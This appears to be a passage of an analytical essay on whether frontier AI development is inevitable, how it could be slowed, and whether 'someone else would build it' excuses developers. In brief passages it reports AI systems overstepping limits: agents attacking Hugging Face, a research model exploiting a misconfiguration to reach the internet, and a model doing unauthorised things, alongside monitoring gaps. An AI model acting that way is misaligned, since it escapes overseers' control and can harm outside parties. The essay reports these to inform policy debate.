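History gives the arrival claim real support. In none of these cases did humanity clearly and permanently give up a technology that offered large, quick benefits and had no substitute. Cloning and embryo editing are too recent to count, and the countries that gave up nuclear or biological weapons usually had something else to rely on. Bostrom's argument about progress elsewhere also gives reason to expect that a permanent ban would get harder to keep. Lovely, who opposes the idea of inevitability, concedes that if people survive for many millennia, "there's no way to know we won't eventually build AGI" (human-level AI).

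Still, "probable, given enough time" would be a fairer summary than "inevitable". Very few technologies have offered such large advantages, so there is little evidence on whether people can refuse one. There is even less evidence for technologies that many of their own inventors think could kill everyone.

History gives much less support to the claim about pace. Penicillin was delayed for 11 years even though no one was trying to stop it, and nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than Kennedy feared. Rules can also hold back something very valuable. Grace reports that from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban may have led to many deaths, so it isn't a model to follow.

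Even Barnett and colleagues don't defend the claim that the pace of AI development is fixed. They write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" for a technology like AI, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which implies that its date can change.

These precedents don't establish that anyone could delay AI by decades. The longest delays mostly involved technologies that were less profitable than AI, or that rivals had less reason to fear. But Grace thinks it is a mistake to go from "we can't stall AI forever" to "we can't stall it at all". Barnett and colleagues count the encryption controls as a failure because they collapsed within five years. If controls on AI slowed it substantially for four years and then collapsed, they would still have provided at least twice the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September 2026.

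## Could frontier AI development be slowed or stopped today?

To slow AI by even a year, governments or companies would have to restrain every developer near the frontier, keep rivals from overtaking them, and check that everyone complied. Developers have given reasons to doubt that this is possible. OpenAI argued in 2023 that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and that a growing number of groups are trying to build it. Amodei argued in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI anyway, and that nobody could enforce a deal with them. There is now much better evidence on these points, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their work.

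### How many companies would have to slow down

Few companies can train a frontier model, mainly because it takes so many chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Experts cited in the report say a leading model could need millions of chips by 2030.

The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. TSMC in turn relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so a government that wanted to limit AI could start by monitoring a few factories.

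A slowdown would probably have to include the four biggest developers, a few other American companies such as Meta and Amazon, and perhaps half a dozen companies in China. Getting them to agree would be hard, but the group is small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) found that the top four models on a widely used index were closed, meaning people can use them only through their developers. The next four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

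OpenAI's argument about falling costs holds for old capabilities but mostly not for new ones. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find better algorithms. But building this year's best model has kept getting more expensive, because developers keep using more chips. So a limit on how fast the frontier moves would have to cover only a dozen or so companies, while a permanent ban on some fixed level of capability would have to cover more companies each year.

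### How soon rivals would catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was by then 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

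Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. For hacking skills, Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide.

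All of these figures exclude unreleased models. Amodei, who knows about Anthropic's unreleased models, wrote in November that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

American companies' lead over Chinese companies limits how much time they can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. After a year, the American companies have made six months of progress and the Chinese companies have made twelve, so they are level. The American companies have delayed their own progress by six months, which is the lead they started with. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer but wouldn't gain any more time.

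On these figures, the United States could gain between three months and a year before China caught up. Amodei hoped for more, an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would probably require a deal with China.

But the example assumes that Chinese companies would move just as fast if they had nobody to follow. Some of them train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a shortcut called distillation, and everyone learns from seeing which ideas worked for the leader. If the followers depend heavily on the leaders, they would slow down too, and the Americans could gain more time than their lead alone would give them. I know of no good estimate of how much more.

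China's bigger handicap is its limited computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated that the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI hardware, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. This compares two sites, not two countries, but the gap in chip production is even larger.

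Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these mean Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of memory would raise Huawei's 2028 output only from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 11%.

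The pace of Chinese AI development depends partly on the American government. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule restricted this in November 2026. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to those overseas chips entirely.

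Export controls can't stop Chinese development, though. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, but notes that they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes one company preparing to do so. Chinese models are only months behind despite the enormous gap in chips, so a shortage of computing power doesn't produce an equally large gap in capability.

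### Whether China would refuse

Nobody has tested Amodei's assumption that China would refuse to slow down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American officials and think tanks came to see AI as a zero-sum contest won by whoever first builds something like human-level AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race that there was little evidence China was racing to build such AI.

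China is building data centres, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a deal on superintelligence, because a government that mainly wanted better factories and chatbots would build them too.

The US and Chinese governments held further talks about AI in autumn 2026. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but didn't say what they were. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI, but it weakens the claim that China won't discuss the subject.

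China has reasons both to refuse and to accept a freeze on frontier AI development. A freeze would lock in the American lead, which is a good reason to refuse. But the country that's behind also has the most to fear from a race it expects to lose, and with 1% of Nvidia's chip output, China might well expect to lose. The only way to find out whether China would agree is to make a serious offer, and nobody had made one when Amodei called a slowdown "untenable".

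### What companies have already paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. OpenAI took these steps because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and its upcoming Astra model might have crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

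OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the company may have lost less than this suggests, because a company short of computing power can use some of the chips that a pause frees. Siddiqui reported in September that OpenAI's shortage was so severe that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

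A second pause followed within weeks. In the second half of September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a misconfigured system to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document why a frontier run is safe before continuing it. Proposing this condition for all its competitors implies that OpenAI thinks they are able to stop.

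Anthropic didn't pause in August. It argued, according to Axios, that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had forced OpenAI to pause. But in November it delayed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, not to any incident. Lotz reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require.

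Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend a few months on the later stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, although the company now has embedded evaluators who might notice.

Even if the delays are entirely sincere, they may not slow AI much. Lifland and colleagues modelled their effects and got these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

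- Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which they think is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime.
- The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.
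- The full 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

Pausing one activity, such as training, can delay AI by much less than the length of the pause, because a company that continues its research will have better ideas when it starts training again. To slow AI by a year, developers would probably have to limit research as well, which is why Lifland favours capping the computing power companies can use for it.

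These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks, at its own expense, and stay in business. OpenAI even remained among the leading developers. But the pauses are poor evidence about what would happen if a company stopped for two years. A company can catch up after a few weeks, and its investors and staff may tolerate the loss, but over two years they would probably leave for its rivals.

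### Choices that changed the danger

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but held it back in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's tendency to do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody knows what harm the shelved model would have done, but OpenAI was able to choose whether to release it to millions of people.

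The Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's choices. The company admitted in August that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models could use tools. It has since extended the monitoring and cut riskier work off from the internet. These measures are incomplete. KSL reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October, and OpenAI can choose whether to fix those too.

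The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The rest came with a generally more capable model. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in, so publishing the weights may have mattered more than filtering the data.

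This is the best evidence for a weak form of the danger claim. A model that is excellent at writing software will tend to be good at breaking into it, even if its developer doesn't want it to be. But the developer still chooses whether to train the model, what safeguards to add and who can use it.

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could object that none of these examples is relevant, because holding back a disobedient coding model is easy compared with controlling something much smarter than its makers. Methods that work on the first may fail on the second. This objection is serious, and no experiment on current models can refute it. But it implies that people should choose not to build superintelligence yet, rather than that they can't prevent the danger.

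### What could defeat a longer slowdown

Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve, and this is the most serious problem for any long slowdown. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 100 chips would fit in a few cabinets. The real rate could be faster or slower, and a slowdown that also covered research would reduce it, but the number of chips needed would very likely still fall.

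The recent acceleration that Amodei attributes to AI doing AI research makes an agreement to slow development harder to negotiate and enforce. If AI systems can find in a month the algorithms that used to take researchers a year, governments have far less time to negotiate, and a three-month lead matters much more. A country that secretly broke the agreement might then get far ahead before anyone noticed.

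On the other hand, automated research also needs chips. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes computing power, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. So for now the companies that could speed up most are the few that own the largest data centres, and inspectors would at least know where to look.

The difficulty of verification depends on what is being checked. Big data centres are fairly easy to find. Cottier and Bye could see from satellite images that villages had been demolished to make way for Horinger. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because from above a building used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their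 customers. Satellite images also can't reveal a better algorithm, which may be a few pages of mathematics.

Inside a cooperative company, embedded evaluators can deal with much of this. METR and Redwood's discoveries at OpenAI suggest that outsiders with enough access find things the company missed. Amodei notes that banking supervisors already work alongside bank employees. It would be far harder for the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres, since both governments would worry about spying. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to draw on decades of arms control to design checks that can work between rivals who don't trust each other. This is a sensible place to start, but nobody has yet shown that such checks work for AI.

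A slowdown also requires governments that want one. Mozilla reported that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it. If a limit on frontier development still let companies publish their models' weights, everyone else could catch up, which would eliminate the lead described above.

None of these problems prevents a delay of several months, and most wouldn't prevent one of a year or two, because data centres can't shrink to a few cabinets that quickly. The problems become much more serious over a decade. A short slowdown could also give people time to work on them, for instance by building the verification tools that *Pacing the Frontier* called for.

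### How the four claims hold up

The **arrival claim** is probably true if people have enough time to develop the technology, since falling costs and better algorithms put advanced AI within reach of more groups each year. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because no government has tried to prevent superintelligence and failed.

The pace claim is false for delays of weeks, because companies have already delayed their own work by that long. It's probably also false for delays of up to about a year, which the United States could cause by binding its own companies and controlling its chips. Whether a longer delay is possible depends on China and on verification, and it's too early to be confident either way. In January, Amodei could fairly have said that a long slowdown would need an agreement nobody yet knew how to enforce.

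The **no-difference claim** is probably close to true about when advanced AI will arrive, but false about how dangerous it will be. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them quit, advanced AI would probably arrive at most a few months later. The delay could be longer if the company that quit was the one the others were following, and much longer if it was Nvidia. The danger depends partly on which company is developing the AI. OpenAI's decisions about monitoring and about GPT-6.1 Astra affected what its models could do to other people, and another company might have decided differently.

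The **danger claim** is false of the models that exist now. Kimi's scores suggest that some dangerous skills come with general capability, but developers can make a model considerably more or less dangerous by how they train, guard and release it. It is still unknown whether any amount of care would be enough to make superintelligence safe. If no amount would be, a careful developer has no better reason to build it than a careless one does.

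## If someone else would build it anyway, is the builder less responsible?

If a leading AI company quit, its rivals would probably build much the same thing within a few months, so the company can argue that it does little harm by building it first. Hinton called this "the normal excuse" in 2023. According to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, people inside AI labs reason that someone else would build it "less responsibly, of course".

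Written out in steps, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If this company doesn't build superintelligence, another company will build it about as soon.
2. The other company's version will be at least as dangerous.
3. So this company makes the outcome no worse by building it.
4. An act that makes the outcome no worse isn't wrong, or at least the person who does it is less to blame.
5. So this company does nothing wrong by building superintelligence, or is less to blame for doing it.

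The first two steps make up the no-difference claim, which is about rivals, so evidence can support or refute it. The fourth step is a moral claim, and someone could reject it even if certain about the rivals. It combines a justification ("isn't wrong") with an excuse ("less to blame"), and the argument might succeed as one and fail as the other.

### The slave trade debate of 1792

People used this argument long before AI. On 2 April 1792, the House of Commons debated William Wilberforce's motion to abolish the British slave trade. Robert Jenkinson, an MP who later became prime minister, admitted that the trade had begun in injustice and was an evil. But he thought other countries would take it over if Britain gave it up, and he had some evidence. In the five years since the British campaign began, the French National Assembly had rejected abolition and Spain had offered a bounty on imported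 slaves. Dutch agents were in Britain negotiating with people in the trade.

Jenkinson also argued that the trade that replaced Britain's would be deadlier. He put the death rate at a little over 3% on English slave ships and nearly 10% on French ones, according to *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, a full report of the House of Commons debate published in London that year. He imagined the Africans asking Britain to continue the trade for their sakes.

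According to Wilberforce's figures, given in a footnote in the same report, British ships had taken 22,600 people to Britain's own islands in the previous year, and more than 2,300 of them had died on the way. That is about 10%, the same as Jenkinson's figure for French ships, so Jenkinson's claim that Britain was the safer slave trader may have been false. AI companies that call themselves the safer builder have even less evidence than he did, because there are no death rates for superintelligence to compare.

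William Pitt, the prime minister, replied near the end of the debate. He said MPs should be extremely sure that other countries would take over the slave trade before they relied on that argument, and he doubted that those countries could. Saint-Domingue, which had taken three quarters of the slaves imported by France's colonies, was in revolt. Other countries would need £1.5 million to £2 million to buy the 30,000 or 40,000 people a year that Britain would stop buying, and they would have to take that money from their other trades.

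Pitt also thought that Britain's choice would affect what other countries did. No country in Europe had "plunged so deeply into this guilt", he said. If Parliament studied all the evidence and still kept the slave trade, other governments would conclude that there was nothing wrong with it, and Britain would have to answer for their crimes as well as its own. But he also argued that if the trade had even a thousandth of the criminality he saw in it, Britain should give it up even if other countries carried on.

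MPs voted for abolition by 230 to 85, but only after adding the word "gradually" by 193 to 125. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, and that year Wilberforce was still answering the objection that other nations would continue it, in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade*. Jenkinson was partly right, since other countries' ships went on taking enslaved Africans to Brazil and Cuba for decades. But after Britain stopped, it used treaties and its navy to press other countries to stop, which it could hardly have done while running the trade itself.

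Boris Johnson used this argument as British foreign secretary in 2016, when MPs proposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He replied that other Western countries would happily take Britain's place "with nothing like the same compunctions", according to *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), by the economists Falk, Neuber and Szech.

### How much risk one company adds

Some simple arithmetic shows what the first three steps of the argument can establish. Let h_f be the chance of catastrophe if a firm builds superintelligence. Let r be the chance that another company replaces the firm if it stays out, and h_o the chance of catastrophe if the replacement builds. If the firm stays out, the chance of catastrophe is r × h_o, because a replacement has to appear and then has to go wrong. The risk that the firm adds by building is therefore:

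h_f − r × h_o

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the firm has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds advanced AI, and that if it doesn't build it, there is a 90% chance that an equally dangerous firm will. The risk is then 10% if the firm builds and 9% if it doesn't, so the firm adds one percentage point, a tenth of what it would add if no one would replace it. But if a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, one percentage point still amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

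Now suppose that the replacement is more careless, with a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The firm adds 10% − 10.8%, or −0.8 percentage points, so building lowers the overall risk. Inevitability alone can't make the added risk negative, because if the two companies were equally dangerous, it would be zero even if replacement were certain. The replacement has to be more dangerous than the firm, and in this example its risk has to be above about 11%. The firm would therefore have to know its rivals' risk to within about a percentage point, but nobody knows how to measure such risks, and the people making the estimate usually work for the firm.

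Timing can change the answer again. Suppose the careless replacement would take a year longer, and a year of safety research reduces the danger by one percentage point. The replacement's risk is then 11%, and the firm adds 10% − 9.9%, or 0.1 percentage points. The firm is the safer builder but still slightly increases the risk, because it builds sooner.

Delaying superintelligence by a year would matter even if it didn't reduce the danger, because everyone a catastrophe would kill would live a year longer. But the delay could also lead to deaths, since about 60 million people die every year and superintelligence might save many of them if it goes well.

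The formula also assumes that one company replaces another, as one arms exporter might take another's order. But an AI company can build superintelligence without another dropping out. If two companies build it and each runs an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%. The second company then adds nine percentage points of risk, rather than the one point it would add if it only replaced the first. The second company would add less if the same mistake would cause both to fail, or if the first superintelligence could protect people from the second.

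A company that uses the replaceability argument to discount the harm it causes must also discount the good it does. If a rival would build superintelligence nearly as soon, it would also bring new medicines nearly as soon. Altman and Amodei both defend building AI partly by pointing to its benefits, and they lose most of that defence if their companies are as replaceable as the argument requires.

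### Responsibility for what would have happened anyway

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the intuitive idea that people can't be responsible for something they couldn't have avoided. He used a kind of example that philosophers now call a Frankfurt case. In *The Inevitable* (1992), Fischer and Ravizza retell one from their 1991 article "Responsibility and Inevitability".

Sam decides, for bad reasons of his own, to murder the mayor. His friend Jack also wants the mayor dead and worries that Sam might lose his nerve, so he has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that can force him to go through with it. Sam never wavers, and Jack never uses the device. Sam couldn't have avoided killing the mayor, but he seems just as guilty as he would be without the device, because it played no part in what he did.

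If Fischer and Ravizza are right, a developer can't escape responsibility just by showing that superintelligence would have arrived anyway. The developer also has a weaker excuse than Sam, who couldn't avoid even his own act, because a company can decline to train a model whatever its rivals do. When Musk explained why he had started building AI, he said he could either watch or participate, so by his own account he had an alternative.

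Frankfurt held that people aren't morally responsible for something they did only because they couldn't have done otherwise. This excuse applies better to someone who would refuse to build superintelligence if the rivals disappeared than to someone who would build it regardless. But neither fully qualifies, since both could have refused.

Fischer and Ravizza don't think people are responsible for every inevitable outcome they play a part in. In another of their cases, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it from hitting the city, but she can deflect it to a less populated part, and she does. Joan may be responsible for which district the missile hits, but she isn't responsible for the fact that it hits Washington, since she had nothing to do with launching it.

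When Amodei says that people can't stop the bus but can steer it, he gives AI developers a role much like Joan's. That role fits a regulator, or a researcher who only works on making other people's models safer. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world. Joan's case would match Anthropic's only if she also launched missiles herself.

Other philosophers think inevitability does excuse people, at least for outcomes. Peter van Inwagen holds that someone is responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, so on his view Sam isn't responsible for the fact that the mayor got shot, one way or another.

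Even if van Inwagen is right, a developer can at most avoid responsibility for the existence of superintelligence in general. The developer would still have to answer for what its own systems did. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish between the general fact that the mayor is shot, which would have been true either way, and the particular shooting, which would have been a different event if the device had caused it. Similarly, a company may be unable to prevent superintelligence from existing somewhere, but it can prevent its own model from shutting down a hospital.

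Knowing about the backup might matter too. Sam doesn't know that Jack's device exists, but AI companies know who their rivals are. In *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, Levy accepts that inevitability normally doesn't excuse anyone, but argues that it might excuse someone who knows about the backup and what it would do. This is probably the most helpful argument for developers in the debate about Frankfurt cases. But Jack's device can't fail, whereas a rival company might run out of money, face a new law or decide to slow down.

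### Harm that several people do together

Bernard Williams's 1973 example of George the chemist resembles the position of an AI developer. George has small children and poor health, and can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the other likely candidate has no such scruples and would do the work with more enthusiasm.

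A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever leads to the most happiness overall, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer left out George's integrity. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and we can't treat our deepest commitments as things to drop whenever other people's plans make it efficient.

Williams's objection applies even to a company that really is safer than its rivals, because in his example the other candidate would be worse than George. But the objection is strongest for people who think the work itself is wrong. Amodei believes building AI carefully is good, so he isn't betraying a principle by doing it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, was closer to George's position.

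In the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village. Each of them steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans, and the villagers go hungry. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover thought it was absurd that this could make the theft innocent, because even an unnoticeable fraction of a harm counts, and each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred villagers.

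Many of the people who help to build AI are like these bandits. One engineer or investor might not noticeably affect how soon superintelligence arrives, but thousands of them together do. Glover's fractions are less useful against someone with an eager replacement, because if another bandit is waiting to take any bean the first one leaves, the villagers go hungry either way.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, although the man would be alive if neither had fired. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

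For superintelligence, the set of acts would be the work of the dozen or so companies near the frontier. Together, they cause whatever harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently, so Parfit's principle applies to them only if coordinated restraint would have prevented the harm. If a thousand other groups were ready to build superintelligence after the leading companies all stopped, those companies could still say that even together they had made no difference. Very few groups have enough chips to do that now, but the developers' argument will get stronger if the cost of building dangerous AI keeps falling.

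Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for what a group does even if they make no difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many planes that one crew's absence would not have saved the city. Kutz thinks the airmen share accountability because each intentionally took part.

Kutz's account fits employees of an AI company well, since they knowingly contribute to a shared project. It fits rival companies badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic aren't trying to build superintelligence together, and each would rather be ahead of the other. Parfit's account is therefore a better basis for holding a whole company responsible even if another would take its place, while Kutz's can be used for the company's engineers.

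### How a consequentialist could reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept that the two shooters did wrong together and still defend the replaceability argument. Parfit's principle gives little guidance to a shooter who knows the other will fire. Suppose he can't save the victim by refusing, but can save a bystander by taking part. If he refuses, he avoids taking part in the killing, but the bystander dies as well as the victim.

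An AI company could say the same about the case where it lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points. With 8 billion people at stake, that would save 64 million lives on average. If the company knew that taking part would have this effect, its integrity would be a poor reason to stay out. Williams himself didn't think integrity always outweighs other people's lives.

But companies, unlike a shooter with a split second to act, don't have to treat the other side's choice as fixed. They can negotiate with rivals and ask governments for laws that bind everyone. They also influence each other by taking part, as Amodei admitted when he wrote that being ahead speeds up the field. A consequentialist has to count all of these effects. A company that only compares itself with its replacement may miss a better option than building at full speed or leaving.

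A consequentialist can also blame someone whose refusal would have changed nothing, because blame itself has consequences. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses before the energy company went bankrupt, received a six-year prison sentence. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". If courts accepted replaceability as an excuse, they could punish fewer people for a fraud when more people were willing to commit it. Likewise, if AI companies could use this excuse, none of them would have to answer for an accident in a crowded field.

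The replaceability argument therefore works better as a reason for a careful company to take part than as an excuse for what happens when it does. If Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it, that bears on whether it should build AI at all. It wouldn't excuse Anthropic for skipping a safety test, because nobody forced the company to skip it and the company could have been more careful.

### How people use the excuse

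Falk and colleagues tested whether people behave worse when someone else will probably do the harm anyway. They offered 124 people, mainly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. All of them first saw a video of mice dying in gas. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others were choosing. Each person who took the money got €10, but if even one member of the group took it, all eight of the group's mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

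Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group had at least one person who took it, so all the groups' mice died. The difference is only just statistically significant, but the economists found a larger one when they replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% of people kept €10 instead of donating. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation, 58.3% did.

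The economists explain this with a simple model of someone who cares only about results. This person multiplies how bad the deaths seem to them by the chance that their choice decides whether the deaths happen, and takes the €10 if the result is less than the money's value to them. If they think the chance is 10%, they will refuse only if the deaths seem more than ten times as bad as losing €10. This is the same calculation as the one for equally dangerous AI companies, where the risk a company adds is the danger multiplied by the chance that nobody replaces it.

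People's choices mostly fitted the model. They took the money more often when they thought it less likely that everyone else in the group would refuse. But 17.9% of those who were sure they couldn't save the mice refused anyway, and the share was almost identical in the charity experiment.

People also used the excuse more with practice. After learning that their group had lost its donation, they chose a second time, and the share who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. The share hardly changed among people deciding alone. In another version, group members chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had done. Of these people, 72.1% took the money, and once one person had taken it, nearly everyone who followed did too.

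In the charity experiment where people chose simultaneously, at least two people in every group took the €10, so nobody could have saved a donation by refusing alone. Each person who took the money could truthfully say that it had made no difference, but each person's choice also helped make that true for the others. The two shooters in Parfit's example are in the same position.

These results come from students and involve small sums. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir also challenged a related 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, which seemed to show that trading in markets erodes people's morals. They reproduced the main result but found that it came from repeating the choice, not from the market. The same criticism doesn't seem to apply to the charity experiment, because people who decided alone behaved much the same the second time.

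Replaceability may still matter in markets. Romagnoli and Ziegler compared markets where people traded a single unit with markets where they traded several. The multi-unit markets made it easier to believe that others would do the immoral trade anyway, and moral restraint disappeared in them, mostly because of that belief. With experience, participants also came to think that others were less moral than they really were. Nobody has run the experiment on AI executives, but if they make the same mistake, they will overestimate how reckless their rivals would be without them, and so how much good they do by taking part.

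People also consider replaceability when they judge others. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, varied how many replacements were available for a person and how likely each was to step in. Across three experiments, participants held a person more responsible when that person was harder to replace. (Wu and Gerstenberg later corrected the paper to say that they hadn't randomly assigned participants to the experiments' two versions, one about people and one about physical objects.) So people may well blame a company less if they believe another would have done the same, though they could be wrong to do so.

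The fact that someone else would build it anyway may excuse a company less if other companies follow its lead. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence the rest of a group, and more still if they know they have this influence. Pitt made the same point about Britain. A leading AI company is in a similar position, since its rivals copy its methods and some train their models on its outputs.

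Whether people use the excuse may depend on what those around them consider wrong. In the 2017 working-paper version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people didn't use it when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did when no norm existed. In the published version (2023), they say only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. Falk's mouse experiment isn't a clear counterexample, because nearly half of the people who decided alone were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, so the norm against it can't have been very strong.

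Biologists have a clear norm against editing embryos to make babies, and when He Jiankui broke it, few of them defended him by saying someone else would have done it soon. AI researchers have no comparable norm against trying to build superintelligence. Companies announce it as their goal and recruit people to work on it, including many who think it could kill everyone.

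## Does pressure from competitors excuse a developer?

A developer that gives up the replaceability argument, which concerns how stopping would affect everyone else, can still say that it would stop if doing so didn't hurt the developer itself so much. Suppose one company is two years ahead of its rivals. If it quit, superintelligence might arrive two years later, so it can't say that its work makes no difference. But its investors and best researchers would probably leave for the rivals, so it can still say that competition pressures it to continue.

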